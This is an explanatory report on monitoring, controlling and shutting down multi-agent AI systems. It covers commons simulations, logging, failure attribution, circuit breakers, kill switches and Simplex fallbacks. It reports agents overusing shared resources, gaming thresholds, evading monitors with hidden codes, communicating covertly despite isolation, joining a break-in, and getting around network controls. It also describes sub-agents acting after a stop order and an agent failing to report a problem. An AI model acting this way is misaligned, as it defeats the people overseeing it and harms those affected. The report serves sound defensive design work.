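Depletion is harder to avoid when current use reduces future supply. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied this with a simulation called GovSim. Five agents share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month the agents choose their catches privately, see what everyone caught, and then talk. The remaining fish then double, up to 100 tons. If fewer than five tons are left, the fishery collapses.

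The five agents can catch 50 tons a month forever, or 10 tons each. If one agent takes 20, the lake recovers to only 80 tons, and the sustainable catch falls to 8 tons each. That agent gains 10 tons now and loses 2 next month, while the other four lose 2 tons each. A catch that used to be safe can also empty the lake. If each agent takes 15 tons one month, the lake recovers to only 50 tons, and catching 10 tons each the next month leaves nothing.

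Piatti and colleagues tested fifteen models on the lake and on two similar problems involving a pasture and a polluted river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 53.3% of runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 46.7%, and most models never succeeded. When an agent instructed to maximise its own profit joined four GPT-4o agents, the success rate fell to 33.3%, a difference of three runs out of 15. Letting the agents talk reduced overuse by 21%.

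The agents also did much better when a prompt asked them to consider what would happen if everyone acted the same way. The prompt, as quoted in *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025), included the largest sustainable catch, so some of the improvement may have come from having that number rather than from moral reasoning.

These results are now mainly of historical interest, but newer models haven't clearly solved the problem. Yuan and colleagues ran GovSim with a 2026 model, Qwen3.5-35B, and no communication. The resource lasted about three of the 12 rounds on average, and about ten when the prompt told each agent to work out a division that all of them would arrive at and take the share that matched its label. When agents used one method of predicting each other's actions, the resource lasted only two rounds. Yuan and colleagues explain that expecting others to harvest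 can become a reason to harvest first. Two other prediction methods did better than no method.

In *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, Rehm (2026) let agents write their own fishing laws as short programs and vote on them. Software then enforced the laws that passed. Each agent needed 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that couldn't cover a shortfall from its savings left the game permanently. When fish were plentiful, every agent lasted all 12 rounds in 75% of runs with laws and 52.5% of runs without them. The difference was no longer statistically significant after Rehm corrected for testing several outcomes.

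When the lake could no longer feed all five agents, laws raised the success rate only from 0% to 2.5%. Giving the group a reserve of 100 units raised it to 27.5%. Rules for dividing a supply can't make up for one that is too small, so a firm should also keep some spare capacity.

The eight models in this experiment included Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini but none of the largest models of 2026, which may do better. The success rates aren't directly comparable with the 2024 figures, because agents in the original GovSim couldn't starve.

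### Ostrom's conditions for lasting commons

People often share resources for generations without ruining them. The political economist Elinor Ostrom studied fisheries, pastures and irrigation systems and, in *Governing the Commons* (1990), identified eight conditions that the lasting ones tended to meet. Most have a counterpart for agents:

| Ostrom's condition | Does it carry over to agents? |
|---|---|
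| Clear limits on who may use the resource | Yes, if the limits apply to principals |
| Rules that suit local conditions | Yes, for example quotas that match how fast the supply refills |
| Users can help change the rules | Yes for principals, doubtful for agents |
| Monitoring of users and the resource | Yes, and more easily, because a service can log every request |
| Penalties that increase with repeated violations | Yes, if they reduce access or fall on the principal |
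| Cheap ways to settle disputes | Yes, where principals share a forum |
| Outside authorities respect the users' right to organise | Only for principals |
| Smaller groups nested within larger ones for big resources | Yes, for example team budgets within a company budget |

The limits have to apply to principals because agents are easy to copy. Suppose five companies run one agent each and the agents share 1,000 credits equally, so each gets 200. If one company starts five more copies, each of the ten agents gets 100 credits, and that company gets 600 in total. In an open environment, the service also needs a reliable way to tell which company an agent belongs to.

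A fine or a damaged reputation discourages people from breaking rules, but Reid and colleagues point out that an agent faces no real consequences for breaking them. Halving an agent's quota still works because it limits what the agent can take, whether or not the agent learns from the penalty. Charging the company responsible for the agent gives its staff a reason to fix it.

Relying on agents to punish each other is also risky. *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) summarises an experiment by Piedrahita and colleagues in which reasoning models avoided paying to punish others and were more likely to take advantage of the group. A service that applies penalties automatically doesn't depend on agents being willing to pay for them. Voluntary restraint has a similar weakness, because a company that limits its own agents leaves more of the resource for competitors that don't.

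Rehm's experiment is a reason for caution in letting agents vote on rules. In a separate test, agents voted on a law that removed one agent from the group. When a preview named that agent, 8.3% of votes were in favour. Support rose to 54.7% when the removal was delayed and the preview showed no immediate effect, even though most voters mentioned the removal in their explanations. Agents can usefully propose rules, but their votes are poor evidence of what their principals would accept.

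### Whether to hide the limits

Another control on shared resources is a circuit breaker, which automatically slows or pauses activity when total use gets too high. Reid and colleagues write that a breaker's trigger conditions "must be opaque to participants so that their agents do not game them."

Suppose a service slows every agent down once they have together used 800 of the day's 1,000 credits. An agent that knows this has a reason to take as many credits as it can before the total reaches 800.

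Even if the figure is hidden, agents may still expect a slowdown, and taking credits early is still the safest way to avoid it. If they can see total use, the first slowdown reveals the figure. The service could change the figure every day, but then an honest agent couldn't tell whether it had time to finish a 300-credit job. Companies also find it harder to challenge secret limits when they are wrong, and harder to change them together, which Ostrom's third condition requires.

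In GovSim, agents managed the lake better when their prompt gave the sustainable catch, which is some indirect evidence for openness. Those agents had no instructions to exploit the others, so the result doesn't show how a selfish agent would use the same information.

A limit that code enforces doesn't need to be secret. Knowing that spent plus reserved credits can't exceed 1,000 doesn't help an agent exceed that limit. Hiding the exact patterns that trigger an investigation, such as a series of purchases just below the approval threshold, is easier to justify because a dishonest company could adjust its agent to avoid them. Tax authorities similarly publish the tax rules but not how they choose whom to audit.

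A public limit is also safer if it applies to each agent's own use. If the service slows each of five agents after that agent has used 160 credits, an agent gains nothing by taking credits early. Idle agents may leave some credits unused, but the service can divide these equally at a fixed time each day among the agents that still need them.

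## Monitoring the whole system

The service that shares out credits can count them because every agent has to go through it. In many joint failures, no single service handles all the actions involved. When agents approve, pay for and delete things through several services, a monitor has to combine their records to track what the group is doing. The monitor can be a program, a model or a person.

### What to record

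Suppose a company pays one $8,000 invoice twice. The supplier emailed the invoice and also uploaded it to a portal, and a different agent handled each copy. The payment service shows two valid payments. An investigator needs six kinds of record to explain them:

| Record | What it shows here |
|---|---|
| Agent identity | Which running copy of the payments agent made each payment |
| Principal | One agent acted for the accounts team, the other for a project manager |
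| Messages | What each agent received, as well as what it sent |
| Tool calls | Each call to the payment service, with its inputs and result |
| State changes | The invoice stayed marked "unpaid" until both payments had gone out |
| Authority used | The grant and the approval behind each payment |

If two agents pay the same invoice, a record of state changes can show why. When it shows that both agents checked the invoice and found it unpaid because the status was updated late, the company has to fix the late update rather than either agent. Including the same task number in every handoff makes it much easier to join records from different services.

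Many logs contain only what agents wrote, which makes failures harder to trace. In *Seeing the Whole Elephant*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) collected complete logs of 220 failed runs and tested whether models could find the step that caused each failure. Their main method found the exact step in 30% of runs with the full log, 19% without the agents' inputs, and 17% when the description of the system was also removed. Their log format has no separate field for the principal or the authority used. A company needs those fields if it has to establish who was responsible, though engineers can debug without them.

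The services should write the log, because an agent's own account of its actions may be wrong. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (Qi, Li and colleagues, 2026) also recommends tamper-evident logs. In a common design, each entry contains a fingerprint of the previous entry, so changing an old entry breaks the match with the next one. Someone who controls the whole log could recalculate every fingerprint, so a copy of the latest one has to be kept elsewhere.

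Complete logs also contain private data. Qi and colleagues suggest redacting it, but redaction can remove the input that explains a failure. A firm could instead keep sensitive text in a restricted store and put only a reference to it in the log.

### Four levels of monitoring

Monitors differ in how much of the system they examine at once. Each level can reveal a failure that the others miss:

| What the monitor examines | Failure it can detect | Why the other levels miss it |
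|---|---|---|
| One action | A payment of ordinary size to an unlisted account | The order of events and the totals look normal |
| One agent's sequence of actions | An agent changes a supplier's bank details and then pays that supplier | Both actions are permitted, and no other agent is involved |
| The pattern of interaction | Two agents approve all of each other's payments | Every payment has the required approval from another agent |
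| Totals across all agents | 200 agents each grant a $40 refund within an hour | Each refund is ordinary, and the agents never interact |

Combined figures can also reveal a change too small to notice in any one place. *Security Considerations for Multi-agent Systems* (2026) describes a group of support agents that starts passing slightly more cases to senior staff. The rate is 1.3 standard deviations above normal, but the group's own monitor raises an alarm only at 2. Suppose *n* groups all drift by that amount. Averaging their figures leaves the shared drift unchanged but divides independent random variation by √*n*, so the average is 1.3√*n* standard deviations above normal. With four groups it is 2.6, enough to raise an alarm. The gain is smaller if the groups' figures normally rise and fall together, for example because all the groups are busier in December.

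Reid and colleagues recommend giving overseers a map of how information flows between agents, to help them detect patterns of interaction. *EAIR* (2026) tested whether such a map helps a language model that audits recorded runs. The auditor found the planted problem in all 44 runs that contained one, whether it had a detailed map, a bare one or none. Because it missed nothing even without a map, the test can't show whether a map would help with harder cases. People may also need a map more than models do.

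A map of communication between agents includes only the channels that engineers knew about and connected to it. In a July 2026 test, investigators from METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found that agents meant to be isolated from each other had been communicating. Monitoring therefore has to include network traffic and shared storage as well as the official message system.

### Checking rules and predicting violations

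The simplest runtime monitor is a program that compares each event with written rules. It is fast and easy to audit, but it often reacts late. *ProbGuard* (Wang, Poskitt and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a household robot that must not leave the kitchen for more than ten minutes while the stove is on. A monitor that checks only this rule raises no alarm until the ten minutes are up.

ProbGuard tries to predict the violation instead. It works in four steps:

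1. Engineers choose a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the stove is on and whether the agent is in the kitchen. Each combination of answers is a state.
2. They record the agent at work and count how often each state follows each other state. In one example, an agent in the kitchen with the stove off turned it on at 31 of 184 steps, or about 17%.
3. A program uses these probabilities to calculate, for every state, the chance that the agent will never reach an unsafe one.
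4. While the agent runs, the monitor looks up the figure for the current state and intervenes if it is below a chosen threshold.

For example, suppose the agent is away and the stove is on. At each step it has a 60% chance of returning, a 30% chance of staying away, and a 10% chance of passing the time limit. Ignoring later trips, its chance of returning in time is

0.6 / (0.6 + 0.1) ≈ 0.86

With a threshold of 0.9, the monitor would intervene as soon as the agent left. But the model gives the same 86% whether the agent left one minute ago or nine, because it uses only the current state. Adding a fact such as "away for more than five minutes" would help. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that poorly chosen facts make the predictions inaccurate.

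They tested the method on household tasks in a simulator, using an agent based on GPT-4o-mini. The monitor either stopped the agent or added a warning to its prompt:

| Response and threshold | Unsafe runs | Tasks completed |
|---|---|---|
| No monitor | 40.6% | 59.4% |
| Stop at 0.3 | 29.2% | 49.0% |
| Stop at 0.5 | 21.4% | 41.1% |
| Stop at 0.7 | 5.2% | 20.3% |
| Stop at 0.9 | 2.6% | 10.4% |
| Warn at 0.9 | 14.1% | 47.7% |

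Stopping the agent at the strictest threshold prevented nearly all unsafe runs, but also most of the useful work. Warning the agent instead preserved far more of that work because the agent could change its plan, but a warning is only an instruction, so the agent can ignore it.

They also tested it on simulated driving, with software that doesn't use a language model. The monitor raised an alarm before the violation in all seven test scenarios, a detection rate of 100%. That figure looks less impressive next to the warning times and the false alarms on safe drives:

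| Threshold | Shortest average warning | Longest average warning | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.01 seconds | 15.84 seconds | 0% |
| 0.5 | 0.01 seconds | 23.02 seconds | 75% |
| 0.7 | 0.77 seconds | 38.66 seconds | 100% |

At 0.7 the monitor also raised an alarm on all the safe drives, so its 38-second warning carried no information. At 0.3 it raised no false alarms, but in three of the seven scenarios the warning came less than a second before the violation. A 0.01-second warning is useless when the check itself takes about 0.1 seconds. The safe drives covered only six scenarios, so the 0% false-alarm rate is weak evidence about other situations.

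Wang and colleagues learned each model from 30 runs, although they calculate that a formal guarantee would require at least 185. None of their tests involved several language-model agents. The method would be hard to extend to them directly because ten agents, each described by three yes-or-no facts, have 2³⁰ (about a billion) possible joint states. A more practical version would track a few facts about the whole system, such as whether total spending has passed 80% of the budget.

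Predictions also become outdated when someone replaces the model or changes the workflow, because the monitor learned from the old behaviour. Research on this is sparse. *Beyond Component Testing* (Mirto, D'Agati and colleagues, 2026) classified 262 papers on validating agents and found that only 14 were mainly about whether behaviour stays acceptable over time.

### Finding the agent and step that caused a failure

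Reading a long log is slow, so researchers have tested whether language models can find the cause of a failure. A common test is Who&When, a collection of 184 failed runs in which people marked the responsible agent and the decisive step. Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems*, used it to test recent models. Its short runs average 9 steps and its long ones 29:

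| Model | Right agent, short runs | Right step, short runs | Right agent, long runs | Right step, long runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 61.9% | 50.8% | 57.1% | 25.0% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 65.1% | 52.4% | 67.9% | 35.7% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 57.1% | 42.9% | 67.9% | 28.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 46.0% | 78.6% | 39.3% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 66.7% | 50.8% | 82.1% | 35.7% |

The best models found the exact step in about half of the short runs and two fifths of the long ones. A random guess would be right about 11% of the time on short runs and 3% on long ones. The percentages imply that Zheng and colleagues used only about 63 short runs and 28 long ones, so Opus 4.8 found the exact step in just one more long run than Opus 5.

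Models have improved since the collection first appeared. *Structural Baselines Matter for Agent Failure Detection and Attribution* (2026) reports that the original step accuracies were 25.5% and 8.8% on the collection's two parts. It also warns that scores depend on where the marked steps tend to occur. If most mistakes come early, a program that always guesses an early step will score well without reading anything.

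A method that only gets close to the right step can still save an investigator time. One method tested in *DeFA* (2026) found the exact step in 27% of runs, came within one step in 41%, and came within three steps in 61%.

People don't always agree on the answer either. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people with software experience examined 536 failures. All three chose the same point in 74% of cases, and at least two did in 96%. For *DoVer*, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2025) reviewed 29 of the Who&When cases and considered the marked answer uncertain in 14. GPT-5 matched the marked step in 53% of the clear cases and 7% of the uncertain ones.

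Some failures have no single cause. In one case from Ma and colleagues, an orchestrator told a web-browsing agent to click a button that didn't exist, and the agent clicked an unrelated one without reporting the problem. In the duplicate payment, stopping either agent would have prevented the loss. Which agent is at fault can also depend on how fault is defined. Who&When marks the earliest decisive mistake, while Chen and colleagues blame a later checker that was supposed to catch that mistake and didn't.

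Researchers can avoid these disputes by creating failures with a known cause. *ReCast* (2026) describes Who&When Pro, whose makers inserted one error into each of many successful runs and kept the 12,326 that then failed. *CoEvo-RSI* (2026) leaves out the single-agent runs because models already find nearly all of the causes in them, which suggests that interaction between agents makes causes much harder to find. However, inserting one error per run leaves out failures that have several causes.

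Investigators can also test a diagnosis by changing the suspected step and rerunning the system from there. Ma and colleagues turned 18% to 28% of failed attempts into successes this way on two sets of tasks. A success can still be luck, because agents vary between runs. When Luan and colleagues reran failed tasks, the same failure recurred only 68% of the time. Replaying the recorded model and tool results up to a chosen point raised this to 81%. Investigators should therefore also replay the run without the change and compare the two outcomes.

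A model's diagnosis is currently accurate enough to help decide where to look first, but not to justify automatic penalties. Even Opus 5 named the wrong agent in a third of short runs and nearly a fifth of long ones.

### The arithmetic of alarms

Suppose a company's agents take 100,000 actions a day, of which 10 are harmful. A monitor catches 90% of harmful actions and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones:

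- True alarms: 0.90 × 10 = 9
- False alarms: 0.01 × 99,990 ≈ 1,000
- Review time at three minutes each: 1,009 × 3 minutes ≈ 50 hours

Fewer than one alarm in a hundred is real, even though the monitor is right about 99% of actions. Catching all 10 harmful actions would add only one alarm. To reduce the workload, the company has to lower the false-positive rate:

| False-positive rate | True alarms | False alarms | Daily review |
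|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9 | 1,000 | 50 hours |
| 0.1% | 9 | 100 | 5.5 hours |
| 0.01% | 9 | 10 | 1 hour |

A second check can filter out false alarms. If it keeps 90% of the true alarms and 5% of the false ones, reviewers get about 58 alarms, or three hours of work, but the two checks together catch only 81% of harmful actions. This calculation assumes that the two checks make independent mistakes.

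False alarms are more disruptive if each one stops the agent. If a monitor wrongly flags 1% of harmless actions and its false alarms are independent, the chance of at least one in a harmless run of 50 actions is 1 − 0.99⁵⁰, or about 39%. Such a monitor can therefore be suitable for choosing what people review but too inaccurate to halt work automatically.

### How much people can review

A reviewer who spends six hours a day on alarms can examine 120 of them at three minutes each, so 1,009 alarms would need more than eight reviewers. Reid and colleagues recommend setting a maximum load for each reviewer. If the queue exceeds it, the system should slow down, pause low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. Otherwise reviewers start approving without looking closely, and the approval figures don't reveal this. In the example, someone who dismissed every alarm would be right 99% of the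 time.

Risk tiers reduce reviewers' workload by sending them only the decisions that need a person. Reid and colleagues would let code handle low-risk, reversible actions and keep human review for actions that are irreversible, unusual, uncertain, high-impact or directed outside the company. Suppose 5,000 of the 100,000 daily actions fall into the second group, including 8 of the 10 harmful ones. The same monitor then sends reviewers about 57 alarms, which take just under three hours to check. The company accepts that it may miss the other two harmful actions at first, because it can reverse them.

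A company that can't examine a whole run has to choose which parts to examine. In *BRA-Audit* (2026), an auditor reads everything between the last approved point and a newly chosen one. If that stretch is safe, the next audit starts from the new point. If not, the system can block, isolate or roll back the affected work.

Planted errors measure how often reviewers catch the errors that reach them. Reid and colleagues suggest comparing reviewers who have plenty of time with reviewers under their normal load, using the same kind of cases. If reviewers catch 95% of planted errors when they have plenty of time but 60% under their normal load, the company should reduce the load before considering retraining. The test needs enough planted errors, because catching 16 of 20 is consistent with a true rate from about 58% to 92%. The system must also block any planted action that a reviewer approves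 by mistake.

Reviewers should also be able to explain a whole run. Reid and colleagues propose testing this by asking them to reconstruct a completed job from the logs, then checking how long it takes and which handoffs they miss. They also suggest leaving some decisions entirely to people, since reviewers who only approve an agent's work can lose the skill to judge it. A reviewer who finds a problem needs the power to stop the agent.

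### Language models as monitors

The argument for using a language model as a monitor is that it can read context. A rule can cap a refund at $100, but it can't determine whether the customer's messages support a refund. A model can also read every message between agents, which no team of reviewers could do. The auditor in *EAIR* found all the problems in its test, which is encouraging, but those problems were planted and another language model graded its answers. The result also doesn't measure how often the auditor would raise a false alarm.

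The main objection is that the monitor may make the same errors as the agents, just as models that vote on an answer often share errors. Reid and colleagues add that a monitor may agree too readily with the agents it evaluates. An attacker can also hide instructions in the material the monitor reads.

As with monitoring for price collusion, training agents on a monitor's scores can teach them to evade the monitor, for example by communicating in hidden codes. Reid and colleagues therefore want developers to keep safety monitors' scores and the content of agents' messages out of training. They also suggest having software paraphrase messages between agents, which removes many but not all hidden signals. An agent's written reasoning doesn't always match what it does, but Reid and colleagues still consider it one of the best sources of information for a monitor.

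Some of the weakness may come from how models answer rather than what they can detect. Zheng and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of a 7-billion-parameter model. The classifier found the right step in 47.6% of short runs, while the model's own answers were right in at most 14.3%. The classifier's accuracy was close to that of the best large models in their test. The method needs access to the model's internals and a set of failures with known causes, so a company that rents a model from a provider usually can't use it.

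The dispute matters less if a model monitor can add alarms but can't approve an action that code has blocked. Its mistakes waste reviewers' time or leave a problem undetected, but they don't weaken the other controls. Using the model to dismiss alarms is riskier, because nobody sees the real alarms it dismisses. A company that uses it this way should send reviewers a random sample of the dismissed alarms and test the model with planted errors, as it would test a person.

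## Stopping agents and limiting the damage

A reviewer who finds agents doing harm has to choose how much of the system to stop. Stopping more of it is more likely to stop the cause, but it also interrupts agents that were working well.

| Kind of stop | What it does | What can continue |
|---|---|---|
| Pause one agent | The agent takes no more steps but keeps its place in the task | Its sub-agents, and anything it has already sent |
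| Revoke access | The agent's credentials stop working, though its model can still produce text | Requests that other services have already accepted |
| Isolate a group | The network blocks traffic between some agents and everything else | Activity inside the group |
| Slow everything | Every agent can act less often | The harm, at a lower rate |
| Shut everything down | Every agent stops and loses its connection to its model | Work queued in other companies' systems |

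Pausing an agent makes sense when the problem may turn out to be harmless. TechTarget's *Why businesses need an AI agent kill switch* describes a way to suspend one conversation or queue of transactions without crashing the agent, so staff can fix the problem and resume. Revoking access is better when an agent has ignored an order to stop, because it works even if the agent doesn't comply. Isolating agents is useful when they may be passing malicious instructions to each other.

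Slowing all the agents down helps when no single agent is at fault. Reid and colleagues imagine an insurance market in which one seller cuts its price slightly and many customers' agents switch to it at once. The seller raises its price in response, and the agents all move to the next seller, which does the same. Pausing one agent would not help, but a compulsory delay between an agent's decision and the purchase would weaken the cycle and give people time to respond.

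Some products can stop agents at several levels. Axios' *The scramble to build AI kill switches before disaster strikes* (2026) describes a switch from the software company MuleSoft that can halt a single request, a session, an agent or a customer's entire account. The switch then blocks the credentials the agent needs. MuleSoft claims that the switch works even if the agent tries to evade it.

### How a circuit breaker works

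The circuit breakers that slow or pause agents when they use too much of a shared resource can react to any other measured quantity too. Programmers first used software breakers to prevent a program from repeatedly calling a service that had failed, and stock exchanges halt trading on a similar principle. A breaker on an agent's refunds would have three states:

1. **Normal.** Refunds go through, and the breaker counts them.
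2. **Blocked.** The count has reached the threshold, so the breaker rejects every refund for a set time.
3. **Trial resumption.** The breaker lets a few refunds through. If they are sound, it returns to normal. If not, it blocks refunds again, often for longer.

Engineers call these states closed, open and half-open, because current flows through a closed electrical circuit.

The trial is harder to judge for agents than for a failed service. A broken service returns an error, but an agent can refund someone who isn't entitled to a refund without causing any error, so a person or a separate check has to examine the trial refunds. The breaker should also release waiting requests gradually, or the backlog may trip it again.

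The breaker's threshold determines how often it stops good work and how late it stops bad work. Suppose a shop's agents normally grant an average of 20 refunds an hour, at random times, and the breaker resets its count every hour. A sudden fault makes the agents grant four refunds a minute. A slow fault raises the average to 30 an hour.

| Threshold | False stops | Time to stop the sudden fault | Average time to stop the slow fault |
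|---|---|---|---|
| 25 an hour | About 4 a day | 6 minutes | About 1 hour |
| 30 an hour | About 1 every 2 days | 8 minutes | About 2 hours |
| 40 an hour | About 1 every 2 years | 10 minutes | About 22 hours |

Raising the threshold from 25 to 40 removes nearly all the false stops and delays the response to the sudden fault by only four minutes. But the slow fault can then continue for most of a day. A second breaker that counts over six hours and trips at 165 refunds would usually catch it within that time, and would rarely stop good work, because random variation matters less over a longer period. These figures assume refunds arrive independently. After a product recall, many honest customers would request refunds at once, and all these breakers could trip.

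Reid and colleagues recommend hard limits on how fast each agent acts, how often it uses its tools and how much it consumes in total. The same limits can apply to all the agents working on one job. They acknowledge that the right thresholds are difficult to find.

Counts can't detect every problem, so some companies use a monitor that reads what agents write to decide when to stop them. OpenAI changed its response procedure after its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, in July 2026. According to Axios, the monitor alerts staff when an agent's reasoning looks dangerous, and if they can't establish within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, they must pause the activity. OpenAI estimates that the monitor would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. The company wants shutdown to be fully automatic for severe problems.

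An automatic stop can't be more reliable than the monitor that triggers it. Anthropic ran its monitoring ten times on each of 40 simulated attacks designed to test it. Half of the attacks escaped detection in all ten runs, so a circuit breaker connected to that monitor would never have tripped for them. The monitor caught only eight of the 40 attacks in all ten runs.

### Why activity continues after a stop

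Ending an agent's process stops only the program running it. An opinion article in Gulf News describes an agent that sends a payment instruction to another system. Stopping the agent may not cancel the instruction, so someone has to check whether the payment is pending or complete. The same applies to an email scheduled for the evening or an order in a supplier's queue.

Sub-agents can also keep running after their parent agent stops. Eurasia Review's *How We Will Know We Have Lost Control Of AI* describes a hypothetical military logistics system whose operator orders a halt after finding bad data. The main screen confirms the order, but a sub-agent keeps redirecting shipments through a separate service until it is too late to cancel them.

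The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) published interim advice on agentic AI security on 20 August 2026. Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Urges Stronger Controls for Agentic AI Systems* reports that formal guidance will replace it. The NCSC wants organisations to be able to "pull the plug" on an agent immediately, Turner reports in *NCSC Publishes Interim Guidance on Agentic AI Security*. It warns that stopping the agent's process may not be enough, and that organisations may also need to restrict the agent's network access and cut its connection to the model.

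Cutting an agent's connections to its model and the network stops it because it needs the model to choose its next step and the network to affect anything outside its own machine. This does not recall requests the agent has already sent. The NCSC also suggests that a proxy, a program between the agent and the services it uses, add the credentials to each request. The agent then never holds the credentials, and staff can revoke its access at the proxy.

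### Shutting down a whole chain of agents

Reid and colleagues recommend recursive shutdown, in which an orchestrator that is shutting down tells its sub-agents to stop too. A platform that runs the agents could combine this with its other controls:

1. The platform prevents every agent in the job from starting new sub-agents.
2. It revokes the orchestrator's permissions and all permissions derived from them.
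3. The orchestrator tells its sub-agents to stop, and each passes the order down.
4. The platform cancels queued requests and asks outside services to cancel any they have already received.
5. It compares the agents that have confirmed the stop with its own list, and forcibly ends the rest.

To stop a multi-agent system, the platform has to block new sub-agents first, because otherwise an agent could start one that misses the stop order. The platform also needs its own list of agents, since a crashed orchestrator can't pass on the order.

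Even a reliable stop order can miss some agents in a large system. Suppose an orchestrator starts ten sub-agents, each of those starts ten, and each of those starts ten, for a total of 1,110 sub-agents. If each stop order from parent to child has a 99% chance of arriving, the chance of reaching an agent at the lowest level is 0.99³, or about 97%. On average, about 32 sub-agents would keep running.

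Reid and colleagues propose handling these orphaned agents with time limits and caps on how many agents can run and how many resources they can use. The NCSC similarly advises giving credentials the shortest practical lifetime. A sub-agent has to inherit its parent's deadline, because if each one started with a fresh 15 minutes, a chain of agents could extend its authority forever by starting successors.

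Together, these limits put a ceiling on what agents can do after a failed stop. With at most 50 agents, ten tool calls a minute each and permissions that last 15 minutes, the ceiling is

50 × 10 × 15 = 7,500 calls

If every call could issue a $40 refund, the loss could still reach $300,000, so the company would also need to limit total refunds.

### Rehearsing a stop

Companies can test all this before an emergency. Tsipursky, in *Broadband's AI Safety Test Must Start With a Failed Stop Command*, proposes a drill for an internet provider. An employee asks a test agent to make several harmless simulated changes, including a queued account update and an unsent message to a vendor. Halfway through, the employee withdraws permission. Someone then checks independently, rather than relying on a green light on a dashboard, that the queued actions stopped, the credentials no longer work, the delegated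 tasks ended and the logs recorded what happened.

Homeland Security Newswire's *Organizations Need to Prove That Their AI Agents Can Shut Down* argues that shutdown drills must test agents as a group. About 700 of the roughly 1,200 supposedly isolated agents that METR found communicating joined the Hugging Face break-in. A drill with one agent would not have tested whether staff could stop the group.

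Drills should also include faults. Reid and colleagues recommend deliberately causing them, for example by making a sub-agent unavailable, delaying a reply or having two tools return contradictory results, and measuring whether the system contains the fault or makes it worse. In a stop test, an engineer could disconnect the orchestrator first, then check whether its sub-agents still stop.

A useful measure is the time between the order to stop and the agents' last effect outside the system. *Eurasia Review* proposes that people must be able to intervene within the time the task requires, which may be seconds for payments and hours for a research job. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, deliberately gave agents internet access during cyber tests, and some took unauthorised actions online. *Eurasia Review* reports that the institute ended the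 runs and isolated the machines within an hour of detecting unusual data transfers.

A single successful drill is weak evidence that a stop mechanism works reliably. If drills are independent, a company needs 59 successes in a row to be 95% confident that the mechanism fails less than 5% of the time. Automation makes it practical to run that many drills. The result still applies only to the agents and faults in the drills, and an agent that resists being stopped might behave differently.

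### Choosing a safe state

A safe state is the condition a system should be left in when normal operation stops. For a purchasing system, this could mean that no agent can make a new commitment, reserved money stays reserved, and a person has a list of every unfinished order. For a building's heating, the safe state is control by a basic thermostat, since turning the heating off in winter could freeze the pipes. Stopping a system in a hospital can also cause harm, because patients may go without care.

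When an agent is stopped also matters. Suppose an agent is moving a customer to a new insurance policy and has just cancelled the old one when it is told to stop. Halting immediately would leave the customer uninsured. The agent's software could instead group the two steps and stop only before or after both, with a short deadline in case the agent gets stuck. Starting the new policy before cancelling the old one would be better still, because a halt in between would leave the customer with two policies.

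The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* describes advice that three US government agencies published in October 2026 for organisations that train and test highly capable agents. The agencies want organisations to preserve the models and their environments as evidence, as far as an investigation requires. Before restarting agents, staff should confirm that the monitors, logs, network restrictions and shutdown mechanisms work.

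### The Simplex design

Sometimes a system has to keep working after its main controller becomes unsafe. Lui Sha and colleagues developed the Simplex design in the 1990s for this problem in control software. A complex controller normally runs the system because it performs well, although nobody can prove it safe. A switch monitors the system and transfers control to a much simpler, verified controller before the complex one can cause an accident.

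Let *R* be the set of conditions from which the simple controller can still keep the system safe. The switch has to give the simple controller control while the system is still in *R*. So at each check, the switch leaves the complex controller in charge only if every condition that controller could bring about before the next check is also in *R*.

A warehouse cart, for example, has a top speed of 2 metres per second. Its simple controller only brakes, slowing the cart by 1 metre per second every second, so the cart needs 2 metres to stop from top speed. If the switch checks twice a second, the cart can travel another metre between checks, so the simple controller has to take over whenever an obstacle is less than 3 metres away. With a 2-metre threshold, the switch might act too late for the cart to stop.

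The same reasoning can work for language-model agents that spend money. Suppose a company must keep $20,000 for wages. Its simple controller is a program that buys only essential supplies, which cost up to $5,000 before the next income arrives, so *R* is any balance of at least $25,000. Ten agents can each spend up to $500 between checks, or $5,000 in total, so the program should take over when the balance falls below $30,000. Without a cap on each agent's spending, no threshold would be high enough, because the agents could spend the whole balance between checks.

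All the agents have to lose access to the account at that point. If the program replaced only one of them, the other nine could spend the money it needs for supplies.

Three requirements limit where the design can be used:

- **A known safe region.** Code can measure a bank balance, a stock level or a server's load. It can't measure whether a customer has been misled, so there is no boundary at which to switch.
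- **A reliable switch.** The agents must be unable to change or bypass it. A language model that misses half of a set of attacks is not reliable enough, and OpenAI's agents found ways around the controls that were meant to keep them off the internet.
- **Enough time.** An agent can email a customer list in less than a second, and no controller can bring it back. Holding outgoing messages for a minute creates time for a check, at the cost of slower work.

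Simplex also needs a simple controller that can do the essential part of the job. A short program can reorder printer paper but can't take over a contract negotiation, so the fallback there is to stop and pass the work to a person, which is safe only if the work can wait. For most office agents, Simplex is probably more useful for limiting spending and computing resources than as a complete safety design.

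### Central or distributed control

Designers disagree about whether one central service should be able to stop every agent. It can act on company-wide totals and stop everything without waiting for teams to agree.

The main objection to a central service is that it is a single point of failure. If it fails open, nobody can stop the agents, and if it fails closed, every agent stops. An attacker who takes it over can halt the company. A badly chosen threshold can also interrupt hundreds of agents that were doing nothing wrong.

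If agents' permissions expire unless a central service renews them, longer permissions let the agents work through longer outages but make them slower to stop. When each permission lasts *L* minutes and agents renew it every *r* minutes, they can work through an outage of up to *L* − *r* minutes, but an agent that the service can't reach may keep acting for up to *L* minutes. With *L* = 15 and *r* = 5, the agents can work through a ten-minute outage, but stopping all of them may take 15 minutes.

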